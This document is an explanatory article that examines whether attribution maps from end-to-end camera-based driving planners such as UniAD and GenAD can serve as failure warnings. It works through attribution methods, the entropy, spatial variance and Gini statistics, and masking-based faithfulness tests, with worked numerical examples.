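# Do attribution maps of a vision-based driving planner track the risks that matter for safety?

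## What is an attribution map, and what would it mean for one to track risk?

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each region of an input image by how much a neural network's output depended on it. Overlaid on the image as a heat map, the scores show roughly what the network was using. Researchers first made these maps for networks that classify pictures, and later for networks that drive cars. Some have since reduced each driving map to a few numbers and found that those numbers shift somewhat when the driving is about to go wrong. It is much less clear whether the numbers measure danger or only something that tends to accompany it.

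### The planner

An end-to-end planner is a neural network that takes camera images and outputs the car's path or controls directly. Older self-driving software splits the job into separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers tune each to its own target. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current end-to-end systems still keep intermediate products, such as a bird's-eye view of the road or a set of detected objects. These systems are end-to-end because training couples all of this to the final driving behaviour.

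UniAD, a 2023 planner that many later papers use as a reference point, is a convenient example. It reads images from six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. It detects and tracks other road users, maps the road and predicts where everyone will go. A final module then produces waypoints, the future positions of the car itself, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes. Researchers usually test the planner on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each, with annotations twice a second. *GenAD* (2024), which presents a similar planner, follows the usual convention of judging the plan at one, two and three seconds ahead. At two positions a second, a three-second plan has six points, so an attribution map for such a planner has to explain twelve numbers, an x and a y for each point.

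Newer planners are larger but have the same basic structure. *TuringPAI* (XPeng Foundation Model Team, 2026) describes one intended for XPeng's production cars. It takes four consecutive frames from seven cameras and returns 72 waypoints covering the next six seconds.

### Three ways to obtain a map

The first family of methods uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly, and standard software computes it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. The output has to be a single number for this to work, so someone must first reduce the path to one, for instance its sideways offset after three seconds. Plain gradients also have a known blind spot. If a red light has already fully convinced the planner to stop, making the light a little redder changes nothing, and the gradient there is close to zero even though the light is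 the reason for stopping. Integrated Gradients, the method in *TuringPAI*, gets around this by starting from a baseline image (often plain black), blending gradually towards the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline, and $F$ is the number that summarises the path. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the map accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs, but the scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, even if it belongs to a pedestrian in dark clothes.

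Masking is more direct. It covers part of the images, runs the planner again, and measures how far the path moves. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines two versions of this test: keeping only a chosen set of regions and checking that the path stays close to the original (sufficiency), and removing the set and checking that the path moves away (necessity). RISE, a method from 2018, applies many random masks instead of searching for a set of regions, and scores each region by the average result over the runs in which it was visible. Masking needs no access to the inside of the network, but it requires one run of the planner for every mask. A half-covered street scene is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of the movement in the path may come from the strangeness of the image.

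Many planners are transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly take weighted averages of pieces of information. These attention weights are positive and sum to one, and anyone with access to the network can read them while it runs, with almost no extra computation. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore class attention maps as intrinsic explanations, separate from the saliency methods that engineers apply afterwards. However, a large weight shows only that one layer drew heavily on one location, and later layers may discard that information. In a planner like UniAD, image features also pass through several internal representations before they reach the planning module, so a weight near the end may no longer correspond to any particular place in the image. Yang and colleagues give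 roughly this reason for not relying on attention.

### From pictures to warning signals

Early attribution maps for driving were made for engineers to look at. *VisualBackProp* (2016) contains maps of a steering network at successive stages of training, in which the lane markings gradually stand out from the rest of the scene. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues showed such a map on a monitor inside a test car in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017). The car used PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that turns a front-camera image into a steering command. Their method multiplies the averaged activity of the network's layers, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families. It ran fast enough for the car's own computer. The researchers wanted the maps to help improve the system and to build trust that it was using the right cues.

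By 2024 a second use of attribution maps was established enough that *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) gave it its own category, "interpretable monitoring". ThirdEye, a system from 2022, had already turned attention maps into a failure alarm. Yang and colleagues extended the idea to six-camera planners by computing three attribution statistics from each map, where an attribution statistic is a single number that summarises the map, such as how concentrated it is. The older use continues in *TuringPAI*, which uses maps to compare two versions of the planner's vision system by eye, describes the differences in words and calls them qualitative.

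A person can ignore an attribution map that looks odd, but when a number computed from the map feeds an alarm, nobody checks the map first. The number therefore needs to be tested against recorded failures, which requires a definition of failure.

### Tests and scores

In an open-loop test, the planner receives images from a recorded human drive and produces a path at each moment. The tester scores the path, but the next images still come from the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car follows the path and the next images show the view from its new position, so small errors can build on one another.

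The same planner can score very differently in open-loop and closed-loop tests. *GaussianAD* (2024) lists an average collision rate of 0.31% for UniAD in open loop on nuScenes, while *ImagiDrive* (2025) lists 88.6% for UniAD in closed loop on NeuroNCAP. These figures aren't a fair comparison, because NeuroNCAP stages encounters that are meant to end in a crash unless the planner reacts. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, using ordinary turns. Four leading planners succeeded in 86–95% of cases when scored under a strict rule on single plans made from recorded frames. The same four passed between 9% and 68% when they had to drive the turns in closed loop, depending on the planner and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The recorded frames all lie on or near a human driver's path, so the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes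 in the open-loop test.

Real crashes are too rare to supply much data, so studies use a risk proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of danger. Two are common in open-loop work. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y^*_t\rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$, $y^*_t$ is the human driver's position, and $T$ is the number of points. If the six points of a plan lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.7 metres from the human's, the ADE is 0.7 metres. For a sense of scale, UniAD's points in *GaussianAD* are off by 0.48 metres after one second and 1.65 metres after three. Most of the error can lie along the road, so that the car is in the right lane but ahead of or behind the human. Over six seconds the compact planner in *TuringPAI*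 has an ADE of 0.16 metres sideways and 0.99 metres lengthwise.

The predicted-collision flag is a yes-or-no proxy. A program places the car's outline at each planned point and checks whether it overlaps any obstacle's annotated box at that instant. A single overlap sets the flag. The collision rate is the share of plans with an overlap, and benchmark papers such as *DriveWLA* (2026) report it beside the distance error. These collisions are hypothetical, and the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does.

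Two scores then describe how well an attribution statistic lines up with these proxies. Suppose the statistic gives five plans the following risk scores:

| Plan | Risk score from the map | ADE | Predicted collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.5 m | yes |
| B | 0.7 | 2.1 m | no |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 m | yes |
| D | 0.4 | 1.1 m | no |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 m | no |

Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The plans rank A, B, C, D, E by risk score and B, A, D, C, E by ADE, so four plans differ by one place between the two rankings. When there are no ties, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / n(n^2-1)$, where $d$ is each plan's difference in rank and $n$ is the number of plans. Here it is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

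AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits the yes-or-no proxy. It is the chance that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random non-failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two failures, A and C, and the three safe plans, B, D and E, make six pairs. Plan A scores above all three safe plans, while plan C scores above D and E but below B. The failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

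The toy set also shows two ways to misread these scores. First, the risk score does well against both proxies even though the proxies are unrelated here. ADE, used to predict the collisions, ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. Second, AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are. Replacing each safe plan with a hundred copies leaves it at 0.83, because the failures then score higher in 500 of the 600 pairs. But an alarm threshold low enough to catch both failures would flag 102 plans, 100 of them copies of plan B.

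### Faithful, on target, predictive

"The map tracks risk" can stand for at least three claims, and any of them can hold while the other two fail.

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the planner's output depended on. Bojarski and colleagues tested this for PilotNet by shifting the marked regions of each image sideways, with a 30-pixel margin around them, and leaving the rest in place. Across 200 images, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is decent evidence of faithfulness, although the margin enlarged the area counted as marked. The maps mostly marked lane lines, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside the road. If a child on the pavement is about to run out while PilotNet is steering by the lane lines, a faithful map marks the lane lines and leaves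 out the child. A statistic computed from that map need not change before a crash either, since the lane lines look the same whether or not the child runs.

A map achieves hazard localisation if it marks the object or place that makes the situation dangerous. A planner might detect a pedestrian but not use that detection when it chooses a path. A map built from the activity of its detection layers would highlight her, but removing her from the image would not change the path. The map therefore localises the hazard but is unfaithful. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) makes the same distinction inside a planner: a strongly active unit shows that the planner has registered something, but a further measurement is needed to show whether the chosen path depended on it. The map would also give no warning if the detection layers responded just as strongly to every pedestrian the car passes safely.

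Failure prediction is the ability of an attribution statistic to separate the plans or moments that go wrong from those that do not. For example, rain at night might break the map up into speckle that neither matches what the planner used nor picks out a hazard. If the planner also makes more mistakes on rainy nights, a measure of speckle will predict mistakes with an AUROC well above 0.5, but a light sensor and the wiper switch might predict them just as well. A careful study therefore includes control variables, which are properties of the scene or the car that could explain the association instead. Speed is one such variable when the proxy is ADE, because a faster car travels further in three seconds and the same timing error produces a larger error in metres.

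How much each claim matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants to know why a planner swerved needs a faithful map. Someone who asks whether the planner took account of a particular cyclist needs the map to be faithful at the cyclist's location. A runtime monitor, which checks the planner as it drives and raises an alarm before a failure, could in principle use a map that only predicts failure, as long as the signal it used on the test drives still correlates with failure on other roads.

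## Why might the pattern of a planner's reliance reveal danger?

An attribution statistic may predict failures before anyone can explain why, but without an explanation it is hard to tell whether the statistic should rise or fall before a failure, or on which roads it will stop working. Researchers have offered two opposing explanations. Yang and colleagues expect failures when a planner relies on too little of what its cameras record, while ThirdEye's developers expect them when the reliance is scattered.

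### Three numbers from one map

Yang and colleagues start from a score for every pixel of all six cameras. They drop the sign of each score and divide by the total, which leaves positive weights $p(c,u,v)$ that sum to one, where $c$ is the camera and $(u,v)$ the position in its image. Their broadest statistic is the entropy of these weights:

$$H = -\sum_{c,u,v} p(c,u,v)\,\log p(c,u,v)$$

Entropy is zero when a single pixel has all the weight and highest when every pixel has the same weight. If the weight is spread evenly over $N$ pixels, the entropy is $\log N$. Halving $N$ therefore lowers the entropy by 0.69 (with natural logarithms), wherever the pixels are and whether or not they are connected.

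Spatial variance measures how far apart the weight lies within each image:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{sp}} = \sum_c s_c \sum_{u,v} p(u,v \mid c)\,\lVert \mathbf{r}_{u,v} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}^{(c)}\rVert^2$$

Here $s_c$ is camera $c$'s share of the total weight, $p(u,v \mid c)$ is the distribution of weight within its image, $\mathbf{r}_{u,v}$ is a pixel's position and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}^{(c)}$ is the weighted centre. Suppose all the weight sits on two small, equal spots 800 pixels apart in one image. Each spot is 400 pixels from the weighted centre, so the variance is about 160,000 square pixels. If the spots are only 80 pixels apart, the variance drops to about 1,600 square pixels, but the entropy stays the same.

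The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the weight falls on the $C$ cameras:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{c'} |s_c - s_{c'}|}{2C}$$

If the front camera has a share of 0.5 and the other five have 0.1 each, the front camera differs from each of the others by 0.4. The double sum counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 4. Dividing by 12 gives a coefficient of 0.33. With six cameras the coefficient cannot reach 1, because even a map with all its weight on one camera gives 10/12.

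| Camera shares | Gini | Entropy of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Six equal shares | 0 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 and five times 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| All on one camera | 0.83 | 0 |

The last column is one part of $H$. The entropy over all pixels equals the entropy of the camera shares plus the average entropy inside the cameras. The camera part can't exceed 1.79, while the part inside the images can reach about 14 at the resolution of nuScenes. $H$ therefore mostly reflects how the weight spreads within images, and the Gini coefficient can change a lot while $H$ barely changes.

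Yang and colleagues found that no two of the three statistics had a Spearman correlation beyond 0.12 in either direction on the nuScenes validation drives, in any of their three planners. When a planner relies heavily on one camera, for example, it is hardly more likely than otherwise to rely on a small patch within that camera's image. They see the weak correlations as an advantage because each statistic then adds its own information. But they also describe all three as measures of "over-reliance", and if over-reliance were a single trait of a plan, the three should rise and fall together.

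### Too narrow or too scattered

The concentration hypothesis is based on the idea that a plan that relies on one small region, or on one camera, can go wrong if something covers or distorts that region. Low entropy, low spatial variance and a high Gini coefficient should then all be warnings. Yang and colleagues present this as a heuristic and do not derive it from more basic principles.

The hypothesis is most plausible when a planner relies on one cue, has no substitute for it, and has a real chance of losing it. For example, a planner may follow the truck ahead instead of the lane lines, and the truck may turn off. In other scenes, narrow reliance is correct. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, most of the content of the six images is irrelevant to what the car should do, so a good plan should depend on a few pixels. The attribution map may then have low entropy even though the planner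 is handling the danger well.

Concentration is also an unreliable sign that the planner has no backup. Suppose that two planners each base a plan to brake on only two regions of equal size, the brake lights of the car ahead and a red traffic light. Planner A brakes if either cue is visible, while planner B brakes only if both are. Covering the traffic light doesn't change A's plan, but it stops B from braking.

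The attribution method of Yang and colleagues adds regions one at a time and scores each by how much it improves sufficiency and necessity. With planner A, the first region restores the path on its own, so it gets all the credit for sufficiency. Removing only that region doesn't change the path, so the second region gets the credit for necessity, because the path changes once both are removed. With planner B, removing the first region is enough to ruin the path, so that region gets the credit for necessity. The second region gets the credit for sufficiency, because the path returns only when both are visible. In both cases, one region has the sufficiency credit and the other has the necessity credit. The entropy is therefore the same for planner A, whose plan survives the occlusion of one region, as for planner B, whose plan does not. A planner that relies on a single cue would have lower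 entropy than B, even though B is more fragile because it fails if it loses either of its two cues.

The scatter hypothesis comes from Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*. They worked with DAVE-2, an NVIDIA lane-keeping network that turns the image from one front camera into a steering angle. Their "attention maps" are gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image, not a transformer's attention weights. In one published pair, the weight forms two clusters along the lane during normal driving, but much of it lies in the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road. They expect an unsure network to produce fainter, more scattered maps, and add that poorly trained networks tend to rely on global properties of the image.

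One pair of pictures illustrates the idea but does not test it. ThirdEye scores a map by its average intensity, its change between frames, and how badly a second network reconstructs it. None of these scores directly measures scatter. Average intensity, for instance, is the same whether a given amount of weight lies along the lane lines or all over the sky. None of the scores is an entropy, although Yang and colleagues describe ThirdEye as using the entropy of attention maps.

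A scattered attribution map is a reasonable warning sign in lane keeping, where the useful evidence is nearly always in the same two places. If snow hides the lane lines and the steering starts to depend on trees, something is wrong. Scatter is a weaker sign for a six-camera planner in a city. At a crossroads, the car may need to account for a cyclist on the left, a van on the right and a light ahead, so the map of a competent plan should be spread out.

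Both hypotheses could be true, so that plans with very low or very high entropy are dangerous and those in between are safe. Suppose five plans have entropies of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the plans at 10 and 14 fail. The plan at 14 scores above all three safe plans and the plan at 10 scores below them, so entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 and looks useless. Yet distance from 12 would separate the failures from the safe plans perfectly. A score that measures how unusual a map is, such as ThirdEye's reconstruction error, could detect this pattern, but a weighted sum of the raw statistics could not.

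Two earlier papers from outside driving, which Yang and colleagues cite as inspiration for their statistics, do not settle whether wide reliance is a bad sign. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of attribution maps for image classifiers. They expected a classifier that uses backgrounds or textures to have a more dispersed map than one that uses the object's outline. The classifiers that coped better with misleading backgrounds did have less dispersed maps, which supports the scatter hypothesis. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) found that, among networks that enlarge low-resolution photographs, those drawing on a wider range of pixels did better. That makes sense for the task, since a brick wall elsewhere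 in the photograph can help to fill in a blurred patch of bricks. Whether wide reliance is good seems to depend on where the useful evidence is, and in driving that changes from one street to the next.

The driving results also give limited information about whether high or low values of a measure signal risk. Yang and colleagues flip signs in their tables where necessary so that a larger value always means more risk, and they do not give the original direction. Their discussion of broader impacts lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that can accompany elevated risk, but their stated hypothesis was that low spatial variance signals risk.

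### Training a planner to have localised features

If the pattern of reliance matters for safety, changing it might improve the driving. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) tested something close to this in a workshop paper, *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They retrained TCP with an extra term in the training objective. TCP is a planner that uses one front camera, the car's speed and a navigation command.

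The term acts on feature maps, the stack of grids inside a network in which each grid responds to a different visual pattern:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_{l}\ \hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$$

Here $\hat{s}^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the activity of feature map $l$ at position $(i,j)$, rescaled so that the most active map sums to one and weaker maps sum to less. For two equally active maps, the sum is about 1 if both are flat or both peak sharply at the same spot. If they peak sharply at different spots, the sum is about 2 and the loss is lower. Training minimises the loss, so this term favours narrow feature maps that lie in different places.

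Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the retrained planner with their own reproduction of TCP in the CARLA driving simulator, using the LAV validation routes and the 100 secret routes of the public CARLA Leaderboard. The table gives events per kilometre.

| Event | LAV: TCP | LAV: retrained | Leaderboard: TCP | Leaderboard: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
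| Collision with a fixed object | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Red-light violation | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Stop-sign violation | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Driving off the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Car stuck | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Collisions with fixed objects and red-light violations fell on both sets of routes. Results for other violations were mixed, and on the Leaderboard collisions with vehicles and departures from the road became more frequent. CARLA combines the violations into a multiplier that starts at 1 and shrinks with each offence. The multiplier rose from 0.60 to 0.63 on LAV and from 0.69 to 0.75 on the Leaderboard, a modest gain in safety. Route completion improved more, from 88% to 98% on LAV and from 83% to 96% on the Leaderboard. When Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added the same loss to a different planner, TransFuser, the multiplier rose from 0.56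 to 0.58, well within the variation between runs.

The proposed explanation for the extra stop-sign violations on LAV is speed. Most stop signs there are words painted on the road, visible only briefly, and the hesitant original planner was more often slow enough to obey the rule by accident. This explanation is sensible, but it also means that a change in driving style can change a violation count without any change in what the planner perceives. The counts that improved may also reflect driving style rather than better perception.

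Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also tried six strengths of the new term on the LAV routes. From strongest to weakest, the average driving scores, which combine route completion with the multiplier, were 42.9, 55.6, 48.2, 44.0, 60.4 and 52.7. Original TCP scored 53.1 in the main comparison. Three of the six strengths were clearly worse than leaving the term out, and the scores show no trend. If localised features made driving safer in any simple way, one would expect the scores to change more smoothly with the term's strength. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared maps only for the chosen version and the original, so their results cannot show whether better maps and better driving went together across the six strengths.

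Surprisingly, the maps became wider after retraining with a method meant to produce sparse and localised features. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn drew them with EigenCam, which highlights the dominant pattern of activity in a network layer, and compared the highlighted area with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. Across four simulated towns, the highlighted area covered 6–9% of the boxes for the original planner and 27–33% for the retrained one, while the share of the highlighted area that fell inside boxes stayed at 1–2%. The highlighted area must therefore have grown, probably several times over. Its overlap with the road (the shared area divided by the combined area) also rose from at most 0.02 to between 0.30 and 0.41. Each feature map may have become narrower even though the combined map became wider. The experiment therefore offers no clear support for the scatter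 hypothesis, and a statistic computed from the combined map might well have moved the other way.

They report one link between the maps and the planner's output, a correlation between total saliency and the steering command. The correlation is positive for the retrained planner (0.12 and 0.19 for its two steering outputs) and negative for the original (−0.22 and −0.06), which they count in the retrained planner's favour. But the sign of a steering command only separates left from right, and the original planner has the stronger correlation for one of the two outputs.

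Even a clean result would not have shown whether a map statistic can warn of a failure. Retraining changes the features, the maps and the driving together, so the maps and the driving can both improve without either causing the other. Comparing two networks also doesn't show how one network's maps change from moment to moment. Suppose that planner C's maps have an entropy of about 12 and 10% of its plans fail, while planner D's maps have an entropy of about 13 and 5% of its plans fail. The safer planner has the higher entropy, but if each planner's failed and successful plans have the same range of entropies, an entropy alarm inside either car would do no better than chance. The studies by Barsbey and colleagues and by Gu and Dong also compare networks, so neither directly tests whether a statistic can warn of a failure in the next few seconds. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn write in their abstract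 that interpretability "correlates" with fewer infractions, but elsewhere they credit it with reducing infractions and improving the driving. The experiment cannot support that stronger claim, because it does not separate the effect of better maps from the other effects of retraining. It does show that retraining can push a planner's features in this direction without making its driving worse overall, if the push is the right strength.

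### Why no link is guaranteed

Because of how they are calculated, the three statistics miss some changes in what the planner relies on. Entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not their locations, so $H$ stays the same if a pedestrian and a billboard of equal area swap weights. The Gini coefficient stays the same if the front and rear cameras swap shares, even though the front camera matters far more when the car is moving forward. Spatial variance stays the same if the whole pattern shifts from the road to the sky.

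Suppose an attribution map has most of its weight on a child at the left kerb. Flipping each camera's map from left to right, without flipping the photographs, would move that weight to whatever is at the right kerb, perhaps a litter bin. The entropy, variance and Gini coefficient would not change, and neither would the output of any formula that uses only these three numbers. These statistics therefore cannot show where a hazard is, even when the map does.

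Dividing by the total also removes the size of each region's effect on the path. In the method of Yang and colleagues, a region's score reflects how far the path moves, in metres. Suppose that in one scene the car ahead scores 4 metres and everything else together scores 1 metre, while in another the scores are 4 centimetres and 1 centimetre in the same places. After division the two maps are identical, but only the first plan is in danger from an occlusion, which is the danger the concentration hypothesis is about.

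A hazard that the planner ignores is even harder to detect, because a faithful map gives it no weight, as with the child whom PilotNet's lane-line maps would leave out. Dividing by the total then hides the omission, because the remaining weights still sum to one, and all three statistics can be the same as on an empty road. Experiments are needed to show whether real planners ignore hazards like this.

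Yang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that three numbers discard spatial structure, and that the statistics measure how a planner distributes its reliance, not whether its path is correct. Any link with failure has to come from regularities in the driving data. Busy junctions, for instance, might both spread a planner's reliance and make it more error-prone. Such a regularity can be strong enough to be useful, but it can also change with the roads, cameras or planner. For example, in their tests on recorded drives, the best single predictor was entropy for UniAD and spatial variance for GenAD.

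## Do the maps show what the planner really used?

Entropy, spatial variance and the Gini coefficient show what a planner relies on only if the attribution map they are computed from is faithful. Yang and colleagues support their maps with tests that cover parts of the images and measure how the planner's path changes. The method that produces the maps works in nearly the same way, so the good test results are less informative than they seem.

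### From six images to one map

The method starts by cutting each image into superpixels, small patches of similar colour whose borders tend to follow the outlines of objects. Patches from all six cameras go into one pool, so a piece of kerb in the front image competes with a piece of a van in the rear one. To score a set of patches $S$, the program runs the planner twice, painting over everything outside $S$ with a fixed baseline value the first time and $S$ itself the second time:

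$$F(S) = -\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y}\rVert + \lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y}\rVert$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original path, $\hat{y}(S)$ is the path from the patches in $S$ alone, and $\hat{y}(V \setminus S)$ is the path from all the other patches. The first term is sufficiency, which is zero at best. The second is necessity, and the two $\lambda$ values set their relative weight.

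Suppose both weights are 1. When only the truck ahead is visible, the path is 0.5 metres from the original, and when only the truck is hidden, it is 3 metres away, so the truck scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. When only a patch of sky is visible, the path is 4 metres away, and when only that patch is hidden, it is 0.1 metres away, so the sky scores 0.1 − 4 = −3.9. Yang and colleagues use both terms because either can mislead alone. Patches that reproduce the path may be redundant background, and hiding a patch may move the path just because it disturbs the planner in a generic way.

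Trying every possible set is infeasible, so the search is greedy. It starts with the patch that has the highest $F$, then repeatedly adds the remaining patch that raises $F$ most, until the pool is empty. A patch's score in the map is how much it raised $F$ when it was added. For $n$ patches, the search evaluates $n(n+1)/2$ sets, or 45,150 for 300 patches.

To reduce the work, Yang and colleagues merge neighbouring patches into groups and rank the groups first. They then rank the patches inside each group, with all the higher-ranked groups already in the set. If 300 patches form 30 groups of 10, the search scores 465 sets of groups and 1,650 sets within groups, about a twentieth of the original number. (The 300 is only an illustration. The paper gives neither the number of patches nor the baseline value.) The shortcut assumes that planners depend on broad parts of a scene before finer details.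 A small, distant traffic light could get little credit if it shares a group with a lot of sky, because the group may rank low and the light would then join after other patches have already restored most of the path.

Even without groups, a greedy search can give equally important patches very different scores. Suppose a planner brakes only when it sees all three of brake lights ahead, a red traffic light and a stop line. As with planner B, which needed both of its cues, the first cue added to the set gets the credit for necessity and the last gets the credit for sufficiency. If the brake lights are added first and the stop line last, adding the traffic light changes nothing, so it scores zero even though the planner can't brake without it. Real planners probably respond more gradually, so the effect should be milder, but a map's entropy will still depend partly on how the search divides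 credit among the patches.

The paper's appendix proves that the greedy search over groups reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if, among other conditions, each addition brings diminishing returns. The imaginary planner violates that condition, since the stop line adds more value after the traffic light has been included than before. Yang and colleagues do not claim that real planners satisfy the condition.

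### Insertion and deletion

The two tests come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test hides parts of the image, from most to least important, and records how quickly the output changes. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. Each test produces a curve, and the area under it is the score. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

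For example, a scene might have five patches of equal size and an output score that starts at 1. If the score falls to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 as the patches are removed one by one, the deletion area is 0.24. With a poor map's ordering of the same patches, the scores might be 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, for an area of 0.82.

Petsiuk and colleagues tracked the probability of a class such as "goldfish". A path has no such probability, so the tester has to choose another measure. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) handles the same problem by measuring the similarity between the original detection and the detection from the partly hidden image. Yang and colleagues use a "planning score", which presumably measures how close the new path is to the original.

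One of the two methods used for comparison is RISE, which hides random parts of the image with coarse grid masks, enlarged to soften their edges. It scores each patch by averaging the output over the masks that leave that patch visible, so irrelevant patches also get sizeable scores. Suppose the output score is 1 when the truck ahead is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, and each patch is visible half the time. The truck then averages 1, while every other patch averages 0.6. Out of 100 patches, the truck gets less than 2% of the total weight even though it alone determines the path. The entropy of a RISE map will therefore be far too high unless the score that irrelevant patches receive is subtracted first.

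The other method is EAGLE, which Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* to explain the words a language model generates about an image. It combines sufficiency and necessity in the same way, but uses word probabilities instead of path distances and runs the greedy search over all patches without grouping them. It is slow on that task too, taking 177 to 804 seconds per image, compared with 12 to 63 seconds for two gradient-based methods. Yang and colleagues treat EAGLE as an upper bound that solves the search problem exactly, but Chen and colleagues describe the problem as too hard to solve exactly and use the greedy search as a substitute, so a better ordering may exist.

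The comparison covers 1,000 random moments from the nuScenes validation drives, and all three methods use the same patches and the same masking.

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | New method | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
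| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | New method | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | New method | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

On BridgeAD and GenAD, Yang and colleagues' method beats RISE by a wide margin and trails EAGLE by a narrow one. They write that this holds for every planner and every measure, but on UniAD the method ties with EAGLE on deletion, and its insertion score is only 0.04 above RISE and 0.10 below EAGLE. Some scores are also quite uncertain. On BridgeAD, the 95% interval for insertion runs from 0.52 to 0.78 for RISE and from 0.68 to 0.86 for the new method. Comparing the methods moment by moment might distinguish them more clearly, but the paper gives only a separate interval for each.

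The new method takes between a fifth and a quarter of EAGLE's time. It is also a little faster than RISE, though that result depends on how many random masks RISE is set to use, because its time grows with the number of masks. A single UniAD map still takes 21 minutes. The validation set has about 6,000 annotated moments (150 drives with 40 moments each), so mapping all of them for UniAD would take 88 days if the maps ran one after another. To serve as an alarm that keeps up with the two annotated moments per second, the method would have to be roughly 350 to 2,500 times faster. Yang and colleagues name this slowness as the method's main limitation and suggest gradient-based or hybrid methods to speed it up.

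### What a good masking score proves

The search tries to maximise the sum of $F$ over every stage of the ordering. At each stage, sufficiency measures how well the path is preserved with only the top patches visible, as the insertion curve does. Necessity measures how far the path moves with those patches hidden, as the deletion curve does. The search therefore optimises almost exactly what the tests measure, using the same patches and baseline value. RISE does not optimise these measures. The search's lead over RISE shows that the search works, and EAGLE's further lead shows that a more thorough search works better, but neither is independent evidence that the maps are right.

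The scores show that painting over the top-ranked patches changes the path quickly. It is harder to say whether those patches mattered in the original street scene, because the planner never saw painted-over patches in training. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that if the insertion test restores an oval region on a plain canvas, a classifier may take it for a balloon, so they start that test from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. In a driving scene, a grey patch across the lane might look like the back of a lorry. If the planner brakes for it, the patch gets a high necessity score even though it originally contained bare asphalt.

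The choice of test also favours certain shapes of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and stays fairly close to it, while insertion starts from a black one. According to the paper, sharper maps do better on deletion, and more dispersed maps do better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary cues early. This is a problem for attribution statistics such as entropy and spatial variance, which measure how dispersed a map is. Choosing an attribution method for its insertion score may also mean choosing one that typically gives higher entropy.

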